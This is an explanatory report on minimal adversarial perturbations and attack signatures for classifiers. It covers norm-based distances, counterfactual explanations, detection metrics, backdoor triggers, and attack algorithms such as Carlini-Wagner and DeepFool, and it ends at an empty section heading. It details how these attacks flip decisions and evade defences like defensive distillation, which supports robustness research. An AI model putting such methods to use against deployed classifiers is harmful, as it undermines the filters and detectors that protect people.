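# Minimal adversarial signatures: finding the smallest input change that flips a classifier, and using it to recognise attacks

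## Classifiers, adversarial examples and attack signatures

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "cat", "truck" or "ostrich" for a photograph. Its developers fit its parameters to many labelled examples until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The resulting classifier can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still change its decision when someone alters an input too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial machine learning covers such alterations and the defences against them. The field began with systems such as spam filters and now deals largely with neural networks.

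Some researchers look for the smallest input change that flips a classifier's decision. Others try to recognise attacks by a signature, a compact description that a defender can check new inputs or models against. "Minimal adversarial signature" combines the two ideas, but it is not a standard term. Researchers use the term "minimum-norm perturbations" when they study the smallest change, "reverse-engineered triggers" when they study hidden behaviour in models, and "attack signatures" or "fingerprints" when they try to identify an attacker's method.

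### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A linear spam filter is a simple example of how a small change can flip a classifier. The filter holds a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words present, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the weights are 2.5 for "winner", 2 for "free" and −2 for "meeting". A message containing "winner" and "free" scores 4.5 and goes to the spam folder. If the sender adds "meeting", the score drops to 2.5 and the message gets through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the distance between score and threshold the gap. The original message has a gap of 1.5, so the spammer has to find changes that lower its score by at least that much.

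The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. For a linear filter it is flat, like a line across a page. For a neural network it is more complicated and usually curved. An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The last layer outputs one score per class (the logits). The softmax function rescales these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people often read as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, so the boundary between "cat" and "dog" lies where those two scores tie for first place.

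Most of the experiments on images use one of two public collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and the usual version of ImageNet has more than a million larger ones in 1,000 classes. Even a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a search for a way across the decision boundary can change any combination of them.

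A searcher can use the gradient to choose which features to change. The gradient of a score with respect to the input has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases slightly. Training depends on a very similar calculation, backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how the error depends on each parameter. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that the same chain of derivatives extends back to the input. To turn a "cat" into a "dog", the searcher computes the gradient of the dog score minus the cat score, then raises the features with positive entries and lowers those with negative ones.

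This works so well because small changes to many features add up. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 features and every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative. If a searcher changes each feature by only 0.01, always in the favourable direction, the score moves by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by less than 0.06. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in this nearly linear way. Another explanation is that networks rely on features that help to predict the label but do not match anything in human perception. Under either explanation, the gradient of a deep network is reliable only close to the point where the searcher computed it, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute it at each one.

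### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, without changing its correct label. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8, the correct label changes too, so a classifier that labels it 8 has made no mistake. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. With images, researchers usually try to preserve the correct label by keeping the perturbation small, as measured by a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a change.

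Not every definition of an adversarial example requires the change to be small. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers any modified input that makes the model misbehave. Serban and colleagues point out that some early work on spam even let the attacker alter every character of a message.

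An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as "ostrich", and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. An untargeted attack never needs a larger change than a targeted one, because the smallest untargeted change is the smallest of all the targeted ones. With only two classes, as in a spam filter, the two kinds of attack are the same.

Research on these attacks began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out which edits would get a message past a filter at the lowest cost to the spammer, which they called the "minimum cost camouflage". A year later, Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer could get close to this minimum just by sending test messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties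 of neural networks*.

Their results also show that this weakness differs from ordinary sensitivity to noise. For one small network that read handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so the directions that cause errors are rare and an attacker has to search for them.

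Attackers outside the laboratory do not always use optimisation to create adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. A defence designed only for optimised perturbations would target the wrong kind of change in this case.

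### What the searcher can see

In the white-box setting, the searcher knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute exact gradients. In two more restricted settings, both usually called "black-box", the searcher can only query the model and observe its outputs.

In a score-based attack, the model's answers include the class scores. The searcher can estimate the gradient one feature at a time by changing the feature slightly, querying the model again, and dividing the change in the score by the change in the feature. This takes 3,072 extra queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, so research on score-based attacks is largely about reducing that number.

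In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the predicted class, so each query reveals only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. An attacker can still find the boundary by taking one picture that the model classifies as a cat and another that it classifies as a dog, blending the two, and repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer switches. Ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the distance between the pictures. This crossing is usually far from the boundary point nearest the original image, so the attacker must then move along the boundary towards that image. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

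A "black-box" attacker knows somewhat more than the term implies. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows its features are pixels and can guess what kind of pictures its developers trained it on. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use full access to that model to craft an attack, and try the attack on the real target. This often works because different networks trained on the same task tend to share weaknesses.

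Defenders usually have more access to the model than attackers do. A company has full access to its own model, although a customer who rents one over the internet may see no more of it than an attacker does.

### What a signature describes

Attack signatures were in use before adversarial examples were studied. Antivirus software compares new files with a database of signatures, each one a sequence of bytes from a known piece of malware or a hash (a short number computed from a file's contents). A network intrusion detection system does the same with traffic, using signatures that might specify a port and a string of characters that a particular exploit has to send.

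Engineers want compact signatures partly for speed, since a scanner may have to compare every file or packet with many thousands of them. A signature that leaves out incidental material, such as library code that the malware shares with honest programs, also raises fewer false alarms. It also helps an analyst find the cause. If the pattern is an overlong field in a request, the bug is probably in the code that reads that field. But a signature that is too short will match harmless data by chance. In random data, a given four-byte pattern occurs about once in every 4.3 billion positions, so a scan of an ordinary hard disk would find it many times.

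A signature can also be too narrow. When spammers began to put their text inside images, filter makers responded in part with hashes of known spam images. Biggio and Roli recount that the spammers then added random noise to the images. An exact hash changes when even one pixel does, so each noisy copy needed a new signature. A signature of an adversarial attack may likewise miss other variants if it is built from only one, a failure which this report calls signature overfitting. Attackers can also target the process that generates signatures. The first known poisoning attack, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from, dates from 2006 and targeted signature generation for computer worms.

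In machine learning, the word "signature" can mean the change made to an input, the trigger of a backdoor, or the traces an attack algorithm leaves. Each requires different evidence to find and supports different conclusions.

A perturbation is the change made to an input, ideally cut down to the part that flips the classifier's decision. It shows what the classifier was sensitive to on that input, but may be useless on other inputs.

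A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training, and the trigger is the input pattern that activates it. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes a poisoned model return a label the attacker chose. Ordinary perturbations exploit unintended weaknesses, whereas a trigger works because the model was trained to respond to it, typically on a wide range of inputs. The signature is therefore a property of the model, so a defender can search for it before any attack arrives, using a kind of optimisation called trigger inversion.

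Traces of an attack algorithm are regularities in the perturbations it produces. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of five attacks, if any, had produced a CIFAR-10 image. The network was right 57.5% of the time from the image alone, compared with about 17% for guessing among six equally likely answers. When the researchers also supplied the true perturbation, accuracy rose to 94.2%. The traces are therefore real, but they are in the perturbation, which a defender does not normally have because the original image is missing. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, call such traces fingerprints. A fingerprint identifies the attack algorithm but does not show which part of the change was needed to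 flip the classifier's decision.

"Signature" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with these. The "spectral signature" in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) is a statistical mark that poisoned training examples leave in a network's internal representations. It helps defenders remove those examples but does not reveal the trigger. In *Securing Deep Generative Models with Universal Adversarial Signature* (2023), the signature is a hidden mark that the owner of an image generator adds to its images so that others can recognise them as generated. The word also has its ordinary meaning in research on adversarial examples against software that verifies handwritten signatures.

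### How to measure detection

A detector typically gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that set off the alarm, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Suppose four attacked inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches three of the four attacks (a true-positive rate of 75%) and flags one of the five clean inputs (a false-positive rate of 20%). With the threshold at 0.75, it flags no clean inputs but catches only two attacks.

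The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the attacked input scores higher in 17 of the 20 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.85, or 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A detector can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would actually use. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's answers and tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against it. Against a standard gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 79.1%, but the detector caught only 21.5% of the attacks when its false-positive rate was held to 1%. On photographs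 of house numbers, against a type of attack absent from its training, the AUC was still 71.5%, but at the same false-positive rate the detector caught only 1.6% of the attacks, barely more than the 1% that random alarms would catch.

Low false-positive rates matter because attacks are usually rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 21.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would find about 22 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs and raise 999 false alarms.

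## What counts as the smallest change

The smallest change that flips a classifier depends on how one measures change and on which inputs one allows. Write x for the original input, f(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to it, and r for the perturbation. A minimum-norm attack tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r being a valid input

Here ‖r‖ is the size of r under the norm the searcher chose. In the targeted version, f(x + r) must equal a particular class. In a fixed-budget attack, the searcher instead sets a limit on ‖r‖ in advance and accepts any change within it that causes an error, so the change is often larger than necessary. The validity condition rules out inputs that could not occur, such as a pixel brighter than white, a negative count for a word, or a form with a required field left blank.

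The smallest perturbation that changes the class ends on the decision boundary, because any shorter one leaves the input in its original class. Two classes tie at the boundary, so *Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020), a lecture from a machine-learning course at Purdue University, advises students to find the boundary and then add a tiny extra step. For ordinary (Euclidean) distance, *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) lists two properties of the true minimum: it meets the boundary at a right angle, and its length is the distance from the input to the boundary. These properties allow a quick check. If a perturbation scaled down to 90% of its length still flips the decision, the original was not minimal.

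Most researchers measure the size of a change with one of four norms. L0 counts the features that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L-infinity is the largest single change. If one feature changes by 3 and another by 4, the L0 size is 2, L1 is 7, L2 is 5 and L-infinity is 4. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its L0 size, but researchers still call it one.

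### The exact answer for a linear classifier

The smallest change that flips a linear classifier can be calculated with a formula. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, s = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is the bias. With weights (4, 3, 0), bias −5 and input (2, 1, 5), the score is 8 + 3 + 0 − 5 = 6. If the decision switches at zero, the perturbation has to lower the score by 6.

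Hölder's inequality, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖r‖p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, limits how far a perturbation r of a given size can move the score. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. A perturbation that reaches the boundary must satisfy |w·r| = |s|, so ‖r‖p must be at least |s| / ‖w‖q. For each of these norms, some perturbation achieves this bound, so the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Chan derives the L2 and L-infinity cases, and the L1 case follows similarly.

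In the example, the L2 norm of the weights is 5, so the L2 distance is 6/5 = 1.2. The weights sum to 7, so the L-infinity distance is 6/7, or about 0.857. The largest weight is 4, so the L1 distance is 6/4 = 1.5, with only the first feature changed. The L0 minimum is one feature. The table lists the size of each of these perturbations in all four norms.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
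|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only: (−1.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second feature only: (0, −2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In proportion to the weights: (−0.96, −0.72, 0) | 2 | 1.68 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Equal steps: (−0.857, −0.857, 0) | 2 | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.857 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. For example, it isn't useful to call an L-infinity distance of 0.857 smaller than an L2 distance of 1.2.

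Requiring valid inputs can rule out some of these changes. If features can't be negative, the second feature can only fall from 1 to 0, which lowers the score to 3 and doesn't flip the classifier. Changing the first feature alone still works, because it only has to fall to 0.5.

The smallest perturbation may also not be unique. The third feature has weight zero, so under L-infinity it can move by up to 0.857 in either direction without affecting the score or the size of the perturbation. Someone who assumes that every changed feature mattered could therefore include one that the classifier ignores.

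With thousands of features, the distances under the three norms differ much more. The earlier example had 3,072 features with weights of size 0.1. If the score is 3.07, the L-infinity distance is 0.01, the L2 distance is about 0.55 and the L1 distance is 30.7. The formula would put the whole 30.7 on one feature, but changing a pixel that runs from 0 to 1 can shift the score by at most 0.1, so at least 31 pixels have to change.

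Choosing the L1 norm does not guarantee a sparse perturbation, meaning one that changes few features, although it is commonly believed to. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked nine image networks on four datasets, using norms between L1 and L2. They set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3, not at L1, and values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness. The result is partly due to the software, since L1 needed a different attack algorithm from the other norms. The attacks also used fixed budgets, so they did not find true minima.

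### Smallest and subset-minimal changes

When features are either on or off, such as whether a word appears in an email, the goal is often to find the fewest edits that flip the classifier. A weaker goal is a subset-minimal change, a set of edits in which undoing any one restores the original label.

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when a AND (b OR c) holds, and all three features start as true. Switching off a flips the output. Switching off b and c together also flips it, and restoring either one returns the output to "yes". Both changes are therefore subset-minimal, but only the first is the smallest.

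A simple clean-up procedure can end at either {a} or {b, c}, depending only on the order in which it tries the features. It starts with all three features off and tries to restore them one at a time, keeping each restoration that preserves the flip. If it tries a first, it restores a but then can't restore b or c, so it ends at {b, c}. If it tries b first, it restores b and then c, and ends at {a}.

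Undoing edits one at a time can also miss smaller sets. For example, if a classifier answers "yes" when an odd number of features are true, changing three features flips its answer. Undoing any one of those edits loses the flip, but undoing two leaves a single edit that works. Researchers in formal explanation avoid this problem by asking which features must be free to take any value, including their original one, for some flip to exist. Under that definition, one pass through the features finds a subset-minimal set. Finding the smallest set can take far more work, since 60 features have about 5.5 million subsets of size five.

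Often, more than one smallest change flips a prediction. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) studied 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features each. For ensembles of decision trees, they tried to list every change that flipped the prediction by altering the fewest possible features. They counted two values of a feature as the same if no tree distinguished them. The search finished within five minutes in 3,327 cases, and the number of equally small changes ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

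Finding a single subset-minimal set took a median of 0.18 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for the full list. These sets had a median size of one feature, but they were not always the smallest. DiCE, a popular heuristic search that doesn't guarantee minimality, changed fewer features in about 13% of cases for the tree ensembles and 20% for neural networks.

### Flips and sufficient reasons

Minimal flips are closely related to explanations of why a classifier gave its original answer. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the answer whatever the other features do, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. For a AND (b OR c), when a, b and c are all true, the sufficient reasons are {a, b} and {a, c}. The minimal flipping sets are {a} and {b, c}.

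Every flipping set must "hit" every sufficient reason, meaning that the two share at least one feature. If a set of edits left a whole sufficient reason unchanged, those values would still guarantee the classifier's answer. Conversely, if a set hits every sufficient reason, the features outside it contain no complete reason, so they cannot guarantee the answer and some change within the set must flip it. The minimal flipping sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that hit every sufficient reason, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that hit every flipping set, so a complete list of one kind is enough to compute the other.

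Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality for a given input in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A year earlier, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had proved a version that does not depend on the input, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. In the example, "a and b are true" guarantees a "yes" for any input, and "a is false" guarantees a "no". Every guarantee of one answer must contradict every guarantee of the other on at least one feature, since otherwise some input would satisfy both. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva also showed how to find the nearest flipped input from the lists of guarantees, by taking the guarantee of a different answer that lies closest to the original input and copying the remaining features from the original.

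*Towards Formal XAI* (2022) states as a lemma that any feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to every sufficient reason, as feature a does here. Sufficient reasons are hard to find for large networks, because proving that a set of features guarantees an answer requires reasoning about every possible value of the others. The neural networks in the 2026 experiments had at most 1,121 parameters, while image classifiers commonly have millions.

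### Counterfactual explanations

If a bank's software rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation shows the applicant the closest input that would have had a different outcome. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example in which the applicant would have received the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example against the same software might be an application that lists two more pets than the applicant owns.

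Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples come from the same optimisation problem. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which described the minimal adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), agree that the two are formally equivalent, but distinguish them by whether the features mean anything to people (a salary, for example, but not a single pixel value). Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds coincide.

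Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual does not. A classifier that made no mistakes would have no adversarial examples but would still have counterfactuals, such as a real 9 that looks like the original 3. The objection seems right, because the shared problem requires only a different decision, whether or not that decision is correct. A solution can therefore be a counterfactual without being an adversarial example. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) makes the missing condition explicit by adding a second function that gives each input its true label.

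In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using images that included some it had already misread. The attack changed the label of about 80% of the misread images to the correct one. These flips corrected errors, so they were counterfactuals but not adversarial examples.

Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, in how close the changed input must be to the original. An attacker can accept one that is merely close, and may even prefer one well past the boundary, because it is more likely to work on other models too. An explanation needs the closest one. If the alternative offered to the loan applicant also switched their recorded gender, gender would look like a cause of the rejection even if the model ignored it. A signature with unnecessary edits would mislead an analyst in the same way.

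### Whether a small change is an unimportant one

A perturbation that flips the classifier's output is important even if its norm is small. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) uses the minimal perturbation to rank features by importance, on the grounds that the features it changes most must also have contributed most to the original decision.

The linear example supports only part of this. The L2 perturbation runs parallel to the weights, so it shows how sensitive the score is to each feature, but not how much each feature contributes to the score. The first two features contribute 8 and 3 points, while the perturbation changes them in the ratio 4 to 3. The ranking of features also depends on the norm, because the L1 perturbation changes only the first feature and the L-infinity perturbation changes both by the same amount.

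A change with a small norm can still change the correct label, as when deleting one word turns "not guilty" into "guilty". Norms also don't reliably match what people see. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, brightening everything by 0.05 has an L2 size of about 2.8, while turning one black pixel white has a size of about 1.7. L-infinity reverses the order, giving 0.05 for the brightening and 1 for the pixel. Duhme and colleagues cite earlier work in which geometrically distorted pictures looked realistic despite large pixel distances.

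Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that L2 attacks may not be a realistic threat for images, but defend them as a simple case that researchers can analyse. This is a fair reason to use L2 to study classifiers, but not to assume that real attackers minimise it.

### Costs that fit the domain

The standard norms also depend on units. Suppose the first feature in the linear example is a length in centimetres, and someone records it in millimetres instead. Its value rises from 2 to 20 and its weight falls from 4 to 0.4, so the classifier's output stays the same. But the second feature now has the largest weight, 3, so the smallest L1 change (if negative values are allowed) alters that feature instead of the first. Units hardly matter for photographs, where all pixels share a scale, but they matter a great deal for loan applications, whose features are rarely directly comparable (*The Hidden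 Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, 2019).

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value and the median, and adding up the results. If that deviation were €10,000 for salary and 1 for the number of loans, the changes in Freiesleben's example would count as 0.5 and 1, for a total of 1.5. The total would be the same if salary were measured in cents. They call this measure a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task. It fails for any feature on which more than half of people share the same value, because the deviation is then zero.

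Categories need a different rule, since there is no natural distance between, say, two occupations. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues assign a distance of zero if a category stays the same and a fixed distance if it changes. Someone still has to decide how large that fixed distance should be relative to a change in a numerical feature.

How much a feature varies in the data may have little to do with how much changing it hurts the attacker. Lowd and Meek therefore gave each feature its own weight per unit of change and added up the weighted changes, which amounts to a weighted L1 norm. In the earlier spam example, the spammer could get the message through by removing "winner", removing "free" or adding "meeting". All three are single edits, so they are the same size under L0. But removing "free" may ruin the sales pitch, while adding "meeting" barely affects it. If a removal has weight 5 and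 an addition has weight 1, adding "meeting" is the smallest change.

MiniFool measures the size of a change relative to the accuracy of the measuring instrument. Flek and colleagues developed it for IceCube, a neutrino observatory made of 5,160 light sensors buried in the ice at the South Pole. MiniFool divides the change in each feature by that feature's experimental uncertainty, squares the result and averages over all features. It then minimises the sum of this average and a penalty for missing the desired output score. If a flip would require implausibly large measurement errors, the sum is smallest when the classification stays the same.

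In 2024 the IceCube collaboration reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, a rare type, where it expected only 0.5 events from background. Flek and colleagues attacked the network that separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, assuming an uncertainty of 10% in each recorded signal. One of the seven candidates flipped. The other six flipped only when the assumed uncertainty was about ten times larger, roughly as large as the signals themselves, which the experiment rules out. In simulations, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos flipped easily, but genuine tau neutrinos did not.

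One fragile candidate out of seven fits the expected background, but with so few events this is weak confirmation. The result also depends on the assumed uncertainties, which were the same percentage for every pixel. When the team applied MiniFool to particle-collision data with more than 600 input quantities, they could not easily estimate each quantity's uncertainty, so they set them all to one. The attack still degraded the classifier, but the size of the perturbation no longer had a direct physical meaning.

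## Searching for the smallest change with gradients

A formula gives the smallest change that flips a linear classifier, but none exists for a neural network, whose decision boundary curves. Researchers therefore use gradients to search for the change. The predicted class has no useful gradient because it stays constant until it jumps, so they replace it with a margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive while the classifier predicts the original class, zero on the decision boundary and negative beyond it. Its gradient shows which small changes move the input towards the boundary.

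A gradient search can only give an upper bound on the size of the smallest working perturbation. If it finds one of size 0.5, a smaller one may still exist. If it finds nothing, a working perturbation may still exist. Lowering the margin also conflicts with keeping the perturbation small, and the main methods differ in how they resolve that conflict.

### A penalty for size

Szegedy and colleagues combined the two aims in one sum. For an image x and a target class, their 2013 attack tries to solve

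minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r), with every pixel between 0 and 1

The loss is small when the network assigns the image to the target class. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's softmax probability. The attack minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from its last few gradients, and takes its name from the optimiser.

They repeated the calculation for different values of c. A large c favours leaving the image unchanged, while a small one allows needlessly large changes. The best value should therefore be the largest that still produces the target class. Their paper has "minimum" here, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead. The result would be exact if the loss were convex, like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss can have many separate low points, and the optimiser may settle in one that isn't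 the lowest.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty but changed most of the other parts. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖r‖² + c·max(highest other score − target score, 0)

The scores are logits. The second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, and from then on only the size of the perturbation matters. An attacker who wants a more confident mistake can replace the 0 with a negative number, so that the target's score has to exceed every other score by a set amount.

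The linear classifier from the previous section shows what c does. Its score is 6 and its weights have an L2 norm of 5, so a step of length d against the weights reduces the score to 6 − 5d. Until the score reaches zero, the sum to minimise is d² + c(6 − 5d). With c = 0.4, the minimum is at d = 1, where the score is still 1, so the attack fails. For any c of 0.48 or more, the minimum is at d = 1.2, the true distance to the decision boundary.

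In this example, any larger c would work equally well. On a real network, a large c makes the first gradient steps follow the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, and the search can end far from the nearest boundary point. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best c's in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. They search for the smallest successful c by bisection. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack.

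*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, describes the search as an algorithm. The program runs the minimisation for one value of c and stores the result if it reaches the target class and is smaller than the best so far. It then adjusts c and repeats this until it runs out of steps or c passes an upper limit. If that limit is too low, the attack can fail on an image that has an adversarial example.

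Carlini and Wagner also needed to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step interferes with optimisers that use momentum. If the clipping is inside the objective, a pixel far out of range has zero gradient and stays there. They therefore write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Any value of w gives a valid pixel, because tanh lies between −1 and 1. A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite w, so the toolbox shrinks the values slightly before converting them.

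Images store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding a very small perturbation can undo the flip. When this happens, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time to restore it. To reduce the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum, they also restart the search from random points around the original image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

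### Vanishing gradients

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy gave perturbations about 25% larger than the logit difference did. They trace this to the softmax, whose output for the target class hardly changes near the original image. For a loss built on that output, the gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary.

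The same effect made a defence called defensive distillation look much stronger than it was. During training, it divides the logits by a constant such as 100 before the softmax, and the network compensates by learning logits roughly 100 times larger. Without the division after training, the softmax outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS with cross-entropy therefore stops where it started, even though adversarial examples are close by. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits, found one for every image they tried. On digits, the average L2 distance was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for an ordinary one.

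Gradients can also fail because of the norm. The gradient of the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent ignores the second largest, however close it is. It lowers one while the other grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change by the amount it exceeds a limit, and lower the limit by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

### Repeated linearisation

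Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoided the constant c altogether. Their method treats the network as linear around the current point and uses the exact formula for a linear classifier to step to the boundary. It then repeats the calculation from the new point until the class changes. If the score is s and its gradient is g, the L2 step is

−(s / ‖g‖²)·g

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the difference in scores by the L2 norm of the difference in gradients. It then steps towards the closest one. If the size of the change is measured in another norm, the formula divides by that norm's dual instead.

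Suppose a classifier with two features has the score x₁² + x₂ − 3, and its decision switches when the score crosses zero. The gradient is (2x₁, 1). From the input (2, 1), DeepFool proceeds as follows.

| Steps taken | Point | Score | Gradient | Distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | (4, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5294, 0.8824) | 0.2215 | (3.0588, 1) | 0.4851 |
| 2 | (1.4640, 0.8610) | 0.0043 | (2.9280, 1) | 0.5537 |
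| 3 | (1.4627, 0.8605) | 0.000002 | (2.9254, 1) | 0.5551 |

The linear approximation ignores the curvature of x₁², so each step falls short by the square of the change in x₁. For the first step, that is 0.4706², or 0.2215. The errors shrink quickly, and three steps almost reach the boundary. The score is still barely positive, so DeepFool multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

The nearest boundary point is at (1.4757, 0.8223), a distance of 0.5536 from the original input. DeepFool's first step covers most of the distance and follows the gradient at the starting point, which is about 14° from the x₁ axis. The perpendicular to the boundary at the nearest point is at about 19°. The later steps turn towards this direction but are too short to make up for the first. Each one takes the shortest route from the current point to the approximate boundary, without taking the original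 input into account. DeepFool's total change is only 0.3% larger than the minimum here because the boundary curves gently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not reach the minimum.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured DeepFool's error on a CIFAR-10 network. Many of its perturbations still flipped the classification when scaled down to nearly 90% of their length, so they had overshot the boundary. Many were also not perpendicular to the boundary, so shortening them would not have made them minimal.

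SuperDeepFool corrects DeepFool by adding a projection. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the perturbation parallel to that gradient. In the example, this moves the end point to (1.4762, 0.8210), where the score is 0.0002. One more DeepFool step returns it to the boundary at a distance of 0.5536, which matches the true minimum to four decimal places.

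On the CIFAR-10 network, the correction reduced the median L2 size from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Repeating the projection several times in succession was less effective. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest that each projection shortens the perturbation and may undo some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. The method can also stop at the wrong point, because a perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle may be the shortest route to one part of it while another part lies closer.

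### Staying close to the original input

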